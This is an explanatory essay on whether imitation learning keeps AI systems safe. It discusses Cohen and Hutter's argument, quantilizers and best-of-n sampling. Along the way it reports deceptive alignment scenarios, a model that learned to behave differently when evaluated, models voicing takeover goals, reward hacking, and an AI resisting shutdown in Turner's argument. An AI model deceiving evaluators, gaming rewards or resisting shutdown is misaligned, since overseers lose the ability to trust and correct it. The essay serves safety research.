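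Raising the stakes tenfold made no detectable difference. When Levy and colleagues let the mixture vary with the stakes, emulation had a weight of 0.64 in ordinary blocks and 0.63 on festival days, and the extra parameter didn't improve the fit enough to justify including it. Choices on the test turns showed no effect either, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one in either direction. The total bonus was at most $3.50, so the stakes were low even on festival days.

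Levy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that emulation was too easy in this game for people to use it sparingly. Participants knew exactly what each boat did and had to infer only what the mentor wanted, which people may do without effort. They think it less likely that people never weigh costs and benefits when they learn from others. A harder game, in which the link between boats and fish was less obvious, would help decide between these explanations.

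A system that already knows a great deal about how the world works may also be able to infer people's goals easily, and doing so can improve its predictions even if prediction is its only task. On turn 4, a system that predicts the mentor from past choices alone would wrongly guess blue, while one that represents the mentor's goal would correctly guess red. Training a system to imitate people accurately therefore encourages it to represent what they want. Representing a goal in order to predict someone is still different from pursuing it, and much of the disagreement about imitators is about whether representing goals leads to pursuing them.

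### How simple copying passes on a map

An agent may also become more flexible by copying others without inferring their goals. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners searching a ten-by-ten grid with walls for rewards worth 25, 50 or 75. For the first ten of 20 episodes, but not afterward, a learner could watch an expert that had practiced in the same grid for 120 episodes.

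Keßler and colleagues gave the learners two crude ways to copy. In one, the learner was biased toward stepping closer to the expert. In the other, it added a bonus to its estimated value of any action it saw the expert take. The researchers combined each with two kinds of individual learning. Model-free learners stored only how much reward their actions had brought. Model-based learners also recorded where each action led, and used this record to rehearse moves they weren't making at the time.

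Every kind of copier beat the best solitary learner while the expert was present. Model-based copiers' maps also ended up closer to the expert's than a solitary learner's map did, especially near the rewards. These copiers learned the layout by following the expert to the important places, without ever trying to find out what it knew.

After the expert left, model-free and model-based learners performed very differently. Model-free learners that had stepped toward the expert did worse than those that had never had one. Model-based learners that had copied in the same way kept improving and eventually did better than the copiers that used a bonus. When Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two rewards, all the model-based learners recovered after an initial drop.

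So an agent that copies only actions can still become good at reaching goals by routes it has never seen, provided it can plan. But the learners' goals in these simulations didn't come from copying, because every learner also received its own rewards. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about a system trained purely to imitate. The learners are more like an imitation-bounded planner, which also has a reward to increase and could use what it learns from people's behavior to find routes that people don't take. The bound would then have to keep the planner from taking those routes.

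### Whether human planning is itself copied

A more radical view than the one discussed so far is that people's long-term planning is itself mostly copied from other people. Many AI safety researchers assume that a learning agent generalizes its reflexes into rules of thumb, and eventually generalizes those into an all-purpose method of planning. On the more radical view, people never take that last step. They pick up separate planning routines from those around them, largely because other people approve of the routines, and each situation triggers whichever one fits.

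For example, many teenagers start looking at colleges because everyone around them does, and few compare college with all the other ways they could spend the next four years. People who order a cake a week before a party may only be doing what they have learned one does before parties, although this looks more like foresight. Even the founder of a technology company, who seems very goal-directed, is playing a well-known role with its own habits, such as working long hours and asking for help.

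The main evidence for this view is introspective. If you pay attention when you start making a long-term plan, you may notice a familiar routine starting up rather than a search through possible futures. The view would also explain why people are so attached to the status quo, and why they tend to change their minds when something socially important happens to them. It is also hard to see how a brain that learns from rewards would connect ordering a cake with receiving it a week later, but the brain wouldn't have to discover that connection if other people supplied it.

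Cultures may have kept the routines that worked, which would explain why people's routines serve their goals as well as they do. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) showed that such selection can work without anyone understanding it. They divided 1,093 people into 12 small cultures of six generations each. Participants in another fishing game chose between baits, then left written advice for the next generation. They couldn't see how well they were really doing, but the experimenters were more likely to pass on messages from those who did well.

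In half the cultures, each bait caught the same fish in every generation. By the last generation of these cultures, 96 percent of messages mentioned a bait and only 24 percent mentioned a fish. In the other cultures, which bait caught which fish changed between generations, and 79 percent of the final messages mentioned a fish. When conditions were stable, selection had favored advice about what to do, and when they changed, it had favored advice about what to aim for, although no participant knew which kind of culture they were in.

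Selection was only one influence. In the changing world, 80 percent of the final messages still mentioned a bait, usually to explain which fish it caught. Selection worked against this information because it was out of date for the next generation, but people kept adding it, apparently to help their successors reason about the problem.

The view faces stronger objections. Introspection is a poor guide to how the brain works, and a search outside awareness might feel exactly like a habit. Learning a method from others also doesn't make it shallow. Children learn long division from a teacher and can then divide numbers the teacher never mentioned, and a planning method could be just as general. People also adapt what they have learned. Somebody who imagines having a certain job and works backward to the first application learned that ambition from others, but the plan may be new. A moderate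 version of the view survives these objections, in which people do some real planning with what they have learned from others, but that learning strongly shapes which plans they consider.

If even the moderate version is right, goal-directedness is less likely to appear in an imitator without warning. It would appear mainly where the training data contain examples of it or where later training rewards it, and designers could shape it there directly. Language models seem to fit this description when they break a programming task into steps much as a programmer would. But most of them have also had reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever planning habits increase the reward. Cultures also select planning habits, but reinforcement learning does so in weeks rather than generations and uses a proxy reward.

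### The argument that no human has ever done it

An imitator could reproduce human goals and human planning and still be safe from the worst outcome, because people's goals and plans have limits. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this position. Michael Cohen is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter is at Google DeepMind. Their argument concerns a highly capable system trained only to predict what a human would do, and it runs roughly as follows:

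1. Such a system will probably imitate people well, because its training pushes it toward being indistinguishable from them.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few people who did gain such control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
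5. So a highly capable imitator would very likely not do this.

Cohen and Hutter use the argument to shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks an imitator would cause extinction. They argue that such a person should have to explain how a process that selects for humanlike behavior could produce something so unlike it, and justify each step.

The first premise is less secure than it looks, because training rewards good imitation on average, in situations like those in the data. A system that acted like a person except once in a million times would pass almost any test, and the exception could still be disastrous. The second premise also describes people who have never run as a million tireless copies, so the historical record can't directly show what a person would do in that position. Plenty of rulers have taken as much power as they could get. If an imitator extrapolated from them,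 the argument would depend heavily on the third premise, that hardly anyone would let humanity die out.

The conclusion is also narrow. It doesn't rule out an imitator that commits fraud as often as people do, or helps to start a war, and it applies only to imitation. Cohen and Hutter expect agents trained to plan competently over the long term to be dangerous, and Cohen has argued elsewhere, with Bengio and others, that keeping such an agent close to a learned imitator may not make it safe.

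### Is optimal behavior simpler than human behavior?

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, which they restate in their own words. One, from the machine learning researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a human would", habits and mistakes included, and learning systems tend to favor simple explanations. An imitator might therefore model people in some of its data as acting optimally, and then act optimally itself in similar situations. For almost any X, the optimal plan would include taking control of the world's resources to ensure success.

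Cohen and Hutter reply that the system has to explain all its data at once. The theory that people act like people nearly everywhere but like perfect optimizers in a few special contexts is more complicated than the theory that they always act like people. They also argue that the objection uses "competence" in two different senses. The people in the data are competent in the ordinary sense, as when they spend hours on the wording of a paper, but none of them has tried to take over the world to make sure the paper was good. Even the most diligent human work is therefore easy to distinguish from optimal behavior of that kind.

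This reply assumes that the system finds one explanation that covers everything, rather than a patchwork of separate rules for separate tasks, and that the data show people's limits clearly enough. The reply works well against a sudden jump to world domination, because the two theories make such different predictions. It does less to rule out small steps beyond human ability. Different experts make different mistakes, so an imitator that learned what their work had in common could leave out many of the mistakes. It would then perform better than any of the experts, without planning anything they wouldn't recognize.

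### Could a planning subroutine take over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has pointed out that a system that can imitate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. The worry is that this part of the system would find that gaining control over people is the best means to most ends.

Cohen and Hutter again distinguish ordinary human planning, which is decent but rather lazy, from planning that would use every available resource. Predicting people requires only the first. Their main reply is that a planner doesn't carry out its plans. It takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose the system is imitating someone who wants to manufacture computers by sending emails and moving money. The planning part may work out which keys that person would press,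 but it doesn't send the emails or move the money. The planner could act on the world by itself only if it were given the problem of which values to write into the computer's own memory to achieve some end, and imitating people doesn't require solving that problem.

The reply depends on the difference between predicting an action and performing it. But designers of AI agents deliberately have the software carry out the keystrokes the model predicts, so the email does go out. This doesn't bring back the original objection, since the plan is still the one a human would have followed, for a human's purposes. It does mean that the agent's safety depends on whose planning the system imitates and how accurately, because planning inside a predictor gives no protection by itself.

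### Could an imitator be deceptive?

The most elaborate objection adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about *deceptive alignment*. Training might produce a network that contains an agent with its own goal. The agent knows that training will alter it if it performs badly, so it imitates people faithfully until training ends, then pursues its real goal once in use. Nobody could tell it from an honest imitator by its behavior during training.

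Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also question the beliefs the inner agent would need, namely that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its answers affect how training changes it, and that later answers will affect the world. Predicting people doesn't require any of these beliefs. An inner agent could do it well while treating each calculation as a self-contained world that ends when the prediction comes out, since it would never have seen its actions affect anything outside that calculation.

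Their second reply is that each training step would tend to weaken such an agent, whatever it did. To imitate a human, some part of the network must predict what the human would do. During training, the inner agent only approves that prediction every time. A simpler component that always approved would work as well, and the network could use the spare capacity to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its trainers stop giving it recordings, it gradually loses the ability to identify artists.

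They don't regard this second reply as conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Training would be less able to weaken the inner agent if the agent shared most of its machinery with the part of the network that imitates. The reply also assumes that training lasts long enough to weaken the agent and rewards only imitation. Developers of language models usually add reinforcement learning, which could make an inner agent useful.

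The reply about beliefs looks weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because language models are trained on detailed accounts of how people build, test and deploy them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. So a model can learn from descriptions alone to behave differently when someone is testing it. This model had no goal to protect, and nothing suggests that it was trying to escape correction, but it had acquired one of the things that Cohen and Hutter thought imitation was unlikely to supply.

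### Goals and villains learned from text

Cohen and Hutter imagine a system that copies what people do, but a language model copies what people write, and people write about schemers, tyrants and murderous computers as well as themselves. Predicting a story requires some grasp of what its characters want. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave the opening of a story to an early version of one of the company's models, which had been trained only to predict text. In the opening, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference.

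Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an author who can write many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users talk to. On this account, an AI assistant's goals are mostly that character's goals, and its traits come partly from the people, robots and villains in the training text.

In one example from Marks and colleagues, researchers began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, the standard aim of a runaway AI in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that anything in the later training encouraged an interest in paperclips. The model apparently supplied a goal that people would expect such a character to have.

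The account also helps explain *emergent misalignment*. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models' outputs began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. The same training didn't have this broad effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would write it if asked.

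Cohen and Hutter also answer an objection based on a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to see its own past actions as the beginning of a tale about an AI takeover and continues accordingly. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a model imitating them would write a vague account of a takeover that wouldn't work even if the character's actions had real effects. This is a good reason to doubt that imitation alone would produce a successful takeover. But human authors can write a convincing threat or a fraudulent invoice, and a model playing a villain could do real damage with either. If other training has made the model more skilled than the authors it imitates, their ignorance no longer limits what it can do.

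In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether stories and other writing about AI change how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, which described AIs in difficult situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The models then answered questions that offered an AI assistant a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as making its successor loyal to its own values. The table gives the share of bad choices.

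| Training text | Questions whose scenarios the artificial documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would produce 50 percent, so the 45 percent may partly reflect the lack of a clear prediction about what an AI assistant would do. The low figures are more informative. Good examples had a large effect even in scenarios they didn't cover, while the effect of bad examples was small and didn't extend to new scenarios. After the usual further training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still did better than the model trained on ordinary text, making bad choices 9 percent of the time compared with 34 percent. The model trained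 with extra bad examples ended up behaving slightly better than the ordinary one, but Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents in other ways did lasting harm.

These were single choices between two written options, so they measure what a model predicts an AI would do more than how persistently it would pursue a goal. But they show that a base policy learned from text depends on the text chosen for training. Designers who want an agent to stay close to human behavior also have to decide how much fiction to include in that text.

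It is unclear how much of a modern assistant's behavior comes from a character. In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character, and whether models that receive more of this training will become less like characters. Models can also stop acting as their usual Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* reports a pattern in several models' internal activity that indicates how far they are acting as the Assistant, and movement away from the Assistant on this measure predicts harmful or bizarre behavior.

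### When models choose their own goals

If language models learned their goals from people, we might expect them to choose goals as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which was two or four ingredients in the right order. Nobody told the players which potions to try or offered them anything extra for learning the recipes. A surprise test at the end measured how many recipes they knew.

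People tended to work through the potions and then go back over the recipes they had learned. About 40 percent of the time, they brewed the potion they had chosen, and they scored 64 percent on the test for those six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test. They often found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, because the models collected successes without learning much. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and had nearly perfect test scores, but its runs varied much less than people's did.

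Asking the models to behave like the human participants had little effect. Asking them to reason step by step improved their results but didn't consistently make their choice of goals more like people's. All five models are now at least a generation old, and Gemini's results suggest that better models may choose goals more like people do. The five models had also been trained with rewards for success, so most were no longer pure imitators.

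The fifth model, Centaur, came closest to being an imitator of people, since its developers had trained it specifically on people's choices in psychology experiments. Yet it was less successful than people at brewing potions and switched between potions more often. Neither this nor the other models' repetition looks like a drive for power. But Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on a system that imitates people well, and Centaur failed to do that in a simple game where the choice of goal was left open. An agent held close to such a model would stay close to something that differs from people in ways its designers may not have noticed.

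## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better human actions

An agent restricted to human actions could still always take the one with the highest proxy reward, and that action may score highest only because the proxy overstates its value. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to reduce this problem. It chooses at random among the better human actions, which limits how much it can rely on any one of them.

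### The definition and the cap

To build a quantilizer, rank the actions in the base policy by proxy reward. Start with the best and go down the list until the actions' base probabilities add up to q. The agent picks among these actions at random, in proportion to how often people take them:

quantilizer(a) = base(a) / q

Actions further down the list get a probability of zero. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. With q at one fifth in the fundraising example, invented emergencies (1 percent of human appeals) and matched gifts (9 percent) make up half of that fifth, and a third of the sponsored runs make up the rest. The agent then invents an emergency in 5 percent of its appeals, asks an employer to match gifts in 45 percent and holds a run in 50 percent. A quantilizer with q at 1 only imitates people, and as q approaches zero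 it becomes a maximizer limited to actions people sometimes take.

An action's probability under the quantilizer is base(a)/q, part of that, or zero. So no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, and a limit on hidden cost follows by adding up over all actions:

Σ quantilizer(a) × cost(a) ≤ Σ [base(a)/q] × cost(a) = (1/q) × average hidden cost of the base policy

With q at one tenth, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times the average for people's actions, a limit the fundraising agent reached. The derivation assumes that no action has negative harm, meaning a hidden benefit that would offset harm from other actions. Designers need only a reason to believe that people's average is low, and don't have to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. The limit applies to a single choice, and an agent that quantilizes again at every step can exceed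 it many times over.

### Common behavior, delegation and power

The cap does not limit behavior that is already common. If people do something at least a fraction q of the time, a quantilizer can do it every time.

An old worry about agents that settle for less than the maximum is that they might build or hire a maximizer to do their work, since that is an easy way to get a good score. MIRI's answer is that people would find it bizarre to hand a decision to a powerful maximizer, so a quantilizer based on human behavior would rarely do it. That answer was better in 2015, when Taylor wrote the paper, than it is now, because it is no longer strange to give an AI agent a budget and tell it to raise as much money as possible. If one fundraiser in 50 does this and it raises more than anything else, a quantilizer with q at one tenth will do it in a fifth of its appeals. The limit on hidden harm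 still holds, but only because the human average now includes the harm done by people's own AI agents, which gives designers less reason to believe that this average is low.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has raised a related concern about power. Turner argues that the best plans for most goals involve keeping options open, and that this applies to quantilizers as well as maximizers. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten outcomes in every possible order, the best outcome requires staying on in nine orders out of ten. A quantilizer that starts with equal probability on all ten outcomes also stays on 90 percent of the time, averaged over the orders, whatever the value of q.

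The example depends on that equal treatment. If people in the agent's position would accept shutdown 99 times in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists at most one time in ten, whatever its goal is. So Turner's argument applies most strongly to a base policy that spreads its probability evenly over possible plans, and less strongly to one modeled on cautious human conduct. It still partly applies to the second kind, because people routinely seek money, allies and promotion, and the cap lets a quantilizer seek them much more often than people do.

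### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward of any policy that guarantees the agent's average hidden harm will be at most 1/q times people's, however that harm is distributed across actions. If a policy gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, and that action happened to be the only harmful one, the policy would break the guarantee. Every policy that keeps the guarantee must therefore cap each action at 1/q times its base probability. The way to get the most proxy reward under that cap is to give the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

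The designer still has to choose q. Suppose the average hidden cost of human actions is 0.02, and the mean proxy reward is 5 for all actions, 8 for the top 10 percent and 9 for the top 1 percent.

| q | Mean proxy reward | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.02 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Moderate selection has the best guarantee. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds 1 to the proxy reward but 1.8 to the hidden harm the agent might cause. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' law, and their theorem on limited optimization supports a similar conclusion.

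The best q depends on a hidden cost that nobody has measured. Among these three settings, one tenth is best when people's average hidden cost is between about 0.011 and 0.33. Above that range imitation is best, and below it one hundredth is best. Choosing too small a q is more dangerous than choosing too large a one. If the true average were 0.2 instead of 0.02, an agent with q at one tenth would still guarantee a value of 6, while one with q at one hundredth would guarantee only −11.

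Taylor reached the same design by a different argument in *Another view of quantilizers*. She assumes the designers know only that the proxy doesn't overestimate the true value by much on average over the base policy's actions. An adversary then picks the worst true values consistent with that knowledge. The agent's best policy is again a quantilizer for some q, except that it should do nothing if the best value it can guarantee is below zero.

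Both derivations assume that the designers know nothing about which actions cause harm. Designers who know more can do better. A charity that suspects the highest-scoring appeals are fraudulent could discard the top 1 percent and choose from the next 9 percent. In the fundraising example, the agent would then always ask employers to match gifts and would raise $5,000 with no hidden cost, compared with a net $3,500 for the ordinary quantilizer with q at one tenth. However, the guarantee would be slightly weaker, since the cap rises from 10 to about 11, and the charity would lose the best appeals if its suspicion were wrong.

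### When the proxy leaves out benefits too

A proxy can omit benefits as well as costs. If the proxy is money raised this week, a quantilizer drops thanking last year's donors, though the thanks may be the reason people give again. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) analyzes the case where the part of the reward that the designers left unstated can be positive or negative. Carey assumes that human demonstrations are good enough for this part to average at least −k, and asks which policy has the best guarantee.

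The answer depends on how large the unstated part can get. Suppose first that it can never exceed some amount c for any action. A quantilizer then guarantees

value ≥ mean proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The last term is new. It covers the possibility that every action the agent dropped had a hidden benefit of c, and that the actions it kept were bad enough to bring the human average down to −k. No policy restricted to human actions has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the best q, but the best q may be 1, which is imitation. In the numerical example above, where k is 0.02, the guarantee for q = 0.1 falls from 7.8 to 6.9 if c is 0.1, and to −1.2 if c is 1. Imitation guarantees 4.98 in both cases. If hidden benefits can exceed about 0.31, the charity should prefer the imitator to this quantilizer.

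If the unstated part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, all the hidden benefit might belong to one action that the quantilizer dropped, and every action it kept might lose c. A maximizer risks the same loss but has a higher proxy reward. So either maximization or imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer in between never does.

If the unstated part of the objective can make actions arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of people guarantees a limit on expected loss. Any other policy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The first action could be very harmful, and the second beneficial enough to cancel that harm in the human average. The policy's expected loss would then grow with the size of the harm, without limit.

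It is debatable which case is realistic. In its summary of Taylor's paper, MIRI concedes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. That could be quite common, since a chance remark can start a war or prevent one. People make both kinds of remark without knowing which they are making, so the effects roughly cancel. An agent that selects strongly for some other goal might keep the bad effects and lose the good ones. For a narrow task with few side effects, the assumption that the hidden benefits are small is much easier to defend.

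### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. The quantilizers learned by behavior cloning from the top fraction of complete human runs, as ranked by the proxy. Carey compared them with an imitator that learned from all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

| Game | Human runs | Proxy reward | What the designers wanted | What the maximizer did |
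|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | being far to the right | reach the finish line quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | leaning forward | stay up and move forward | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | score in the game | a high score without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q were barely better than it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

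The theory would have predicted success in Video Pinball instead. Only that task came with a guarantee, because the unstated part of its reward was a penalty and could never be positive. The number of runs may partly explain the results. The top 1 percent was 38 runs in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a neural network. In Video Pinball, the quantilizers' proxy reward didn't rise consistently as q fell, so they weren't reliably selecting for it, which the theory assumes they do. Hopper also had a helpful proxy, since human players who leaned forward more tended to perform better.

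*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already shown that randomizing can help even without human data. Suppose 100 situations appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but at most five of them are false and have a true reward of zero. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random gets at least 0.855 on average, while a maximizer may choose a false one. The benefit depends on good situations outnumbering false ones, and on the agent being able to stay where the reward is high.

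These results are dated, since Carey's networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units each and later experiments have mostly studied a simpler relative of the quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, last revised in December 2024, still describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build.

### The problem of training one

One difficulty is that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer. A researcher who had proposed making AIs averse to risk called this an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. The obvious method is to draw many actions from the base policy, score them and choose at random from the top fraction q. This works for moderate q, but with q at one in a million, the agent would need about a million draws to find one action that qualifies, and each draw might be a plan for a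 month's work.

One proposed alternative trains the agent against a bettor, a second system that bets at fixed odds that an action came from the agent and not from the base policy. If the agent overuses any kind of action by more than the odds allow, the bettor makes money and the agent is penalized. This avoids the million draws, but it protects only against the kinds of overuse that the bettor can learn to recognize.

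A quantilizer also needs a base policy with some spread. A very good predictor might predict one particular fundraiser's next action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the broader objection that the method assumes a trusted distribution of actions without explaining where one would come from.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models already use something close to a quantilizer. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a request, a *reward model* (a network trained to predict people's preferences) scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model that writes the answers is the base policy, and the reward model supplies the proxy reward.

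Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because an answer must be drawn to be selected, and its chance of appearing in n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. An answer the base policy would never give stays impossible. Adding up the hidden harm of each answer, weighted by its probability, shows that the average rises at most n-fold, as in the argument for quantilizers.

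Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had often stated as the exact value. If a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers it writes, while the formula keeps growing without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n is not too large and every individual answer is very unlikely, as long texts usually are.

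The following table compares the two methods when both have a tenfold cap, assuming that no single answer has much probability.

| | Base policy | Best of 10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile of the chosen answer by proxy reward | 50 | 91 | 95 |
| Chance of an answer from the top 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| Chance of an answer from the top 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| KL divergence in nats | 0 | 1.40 | 2.30 |

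The quantilizer picks answers that score higher on the proxy than best-of-n's, as the optimality result implies. But both are almost equally likely to pick from the top 1 percent, where a gamed answer would probably be, so best-of-n's lower divergence gives almost no extra protection against rare exploits. The two designs are also easy to combine. An agent that draws 100 answers and picks at random among the ten best has the same tenfold cap.

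*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws. If one answer in 1,000 fools the reward model into giving it the top score, the user sees such an answer 1 percent of the time with ten draws, 9.5 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000. Beirami and colleagues mention work in which attackers used the same effect to get around a model's safeguards, sampling repeatedly and keeping the most useful failure.

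### A maximizer with a few bits to spend

A common criticism is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with few options to choose from. Best-of-n makes this easier to assess, because picking one of n draws takes log₂ n bits of information. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 corresponds to about 3.3 bits, and one with q = 1/1,000,000 to about 20.

Critics argue that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer with limited output. Suppose a random number generator produces a long numbered list of plans from the base policy, and a perfect maximizer may output only a 20-bit number. The maximizer can pick the best of about a million plans, so it does roughly as well as the corresponding quantilizer. Conversely, if the base policy gives reasonable probability to any plan with a short description, then a plan that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer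 with a small enough q will find it. Critics add that AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by limiting its output and found this unsatisfactory, so they should be no happier with quantilizers.

The comparison is useful but proves less than the critics want. It holds only up to a constant number of bits, and every bit doubles the cap on hidden harm, so a constant of ten bits, which hardly matters in a theory of description lengths, would multiply that cap by 1,024. More importantly, the second half of the argument needs a base policy that favors short descriptions, and human behavior doesn't favor them. A program that does something terrible may be short, yet almost nobody would run it. Using 3.3 bits to choose among ten letters that a fundraiser might have written is different from using them to compose anything at all. A quantilizer's safety therefore comes mostly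 from its base policy, and the small number of bits matters because it keeps the agent close to that policy.

### How more samples lead to worse answers

Best-of-n games its reward without any training. *Whether or Where?* (2026) defines this kind of gaming as a decline caused entirely by the number of samples. It also points out that developers usually grade reward models by average accuracy over typical answers, which reveals little about accuracy on the top 1 percent of answers. With 100 draws, the winner comes from that top 1 percent 63 percent of the time.

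The cap limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If its squared error averages ε² over the base policy's answers, it averages at most nε² over the winners, so the typical error can grow by a factor of up to √n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that growth on this scale can happen. It constructs cases where an overrated answer is just common enough to appear among the n draws at least 95 percent of the time, and best-of-n then falls short of a good policy by an amount proportional to √n × ε.

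Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as n, the number of answers drawn, grows. This is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score falls between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. The chance of a good answer is then 20 percent with one draw, 30 percent with three, 3 percent with 25 and 63 percent with 1,000, so it reverses direction twice. The theorem holds if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, which is how people usually picture reward gaming. But designers who see performance decline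 can't be sure in general that they have found the best n.

In practice, performance often rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer each question up to 512 times and used a reward model to pick one answer. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and dropped to 71.5 percent with 512 draws. On varied reasoning puzzles unlike the mathematics, it fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. The same model had written all the answers, so limiting the choice to what the base policy might write did not prevent bad choices.

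A milder version of this occurs in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot policy on 60 simulated tasks, such as handing over a can of soda without touching a person's hand. The policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator predicted the results of each and scored them for progress and safety. The researchers then deliberately added faults to the simulator, such as errors of about ten centimeters in objects' positions.

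Across all the tasks, more candidates still helped. Going from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with a faulty simulator, compared with 49.8 percent with a perfect one. Episodes with a safety violation fell only from 10.3 to 9.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent with a perfect simulator. In some tasks the extra candidates did harm. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from four of ten runs to eight of ten as the candidates increased from five to 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the effect, and ten runs is a small sample, so the pooled figures are a better guide to how often extra candidates do harm.

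They also tried a safety filter that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. When the object positions contained errors, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger search finds more movements that look safe only because the simulator is wrong, and no filter that relies on the same simulator can remove them.

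### Hedging against a bad proxy

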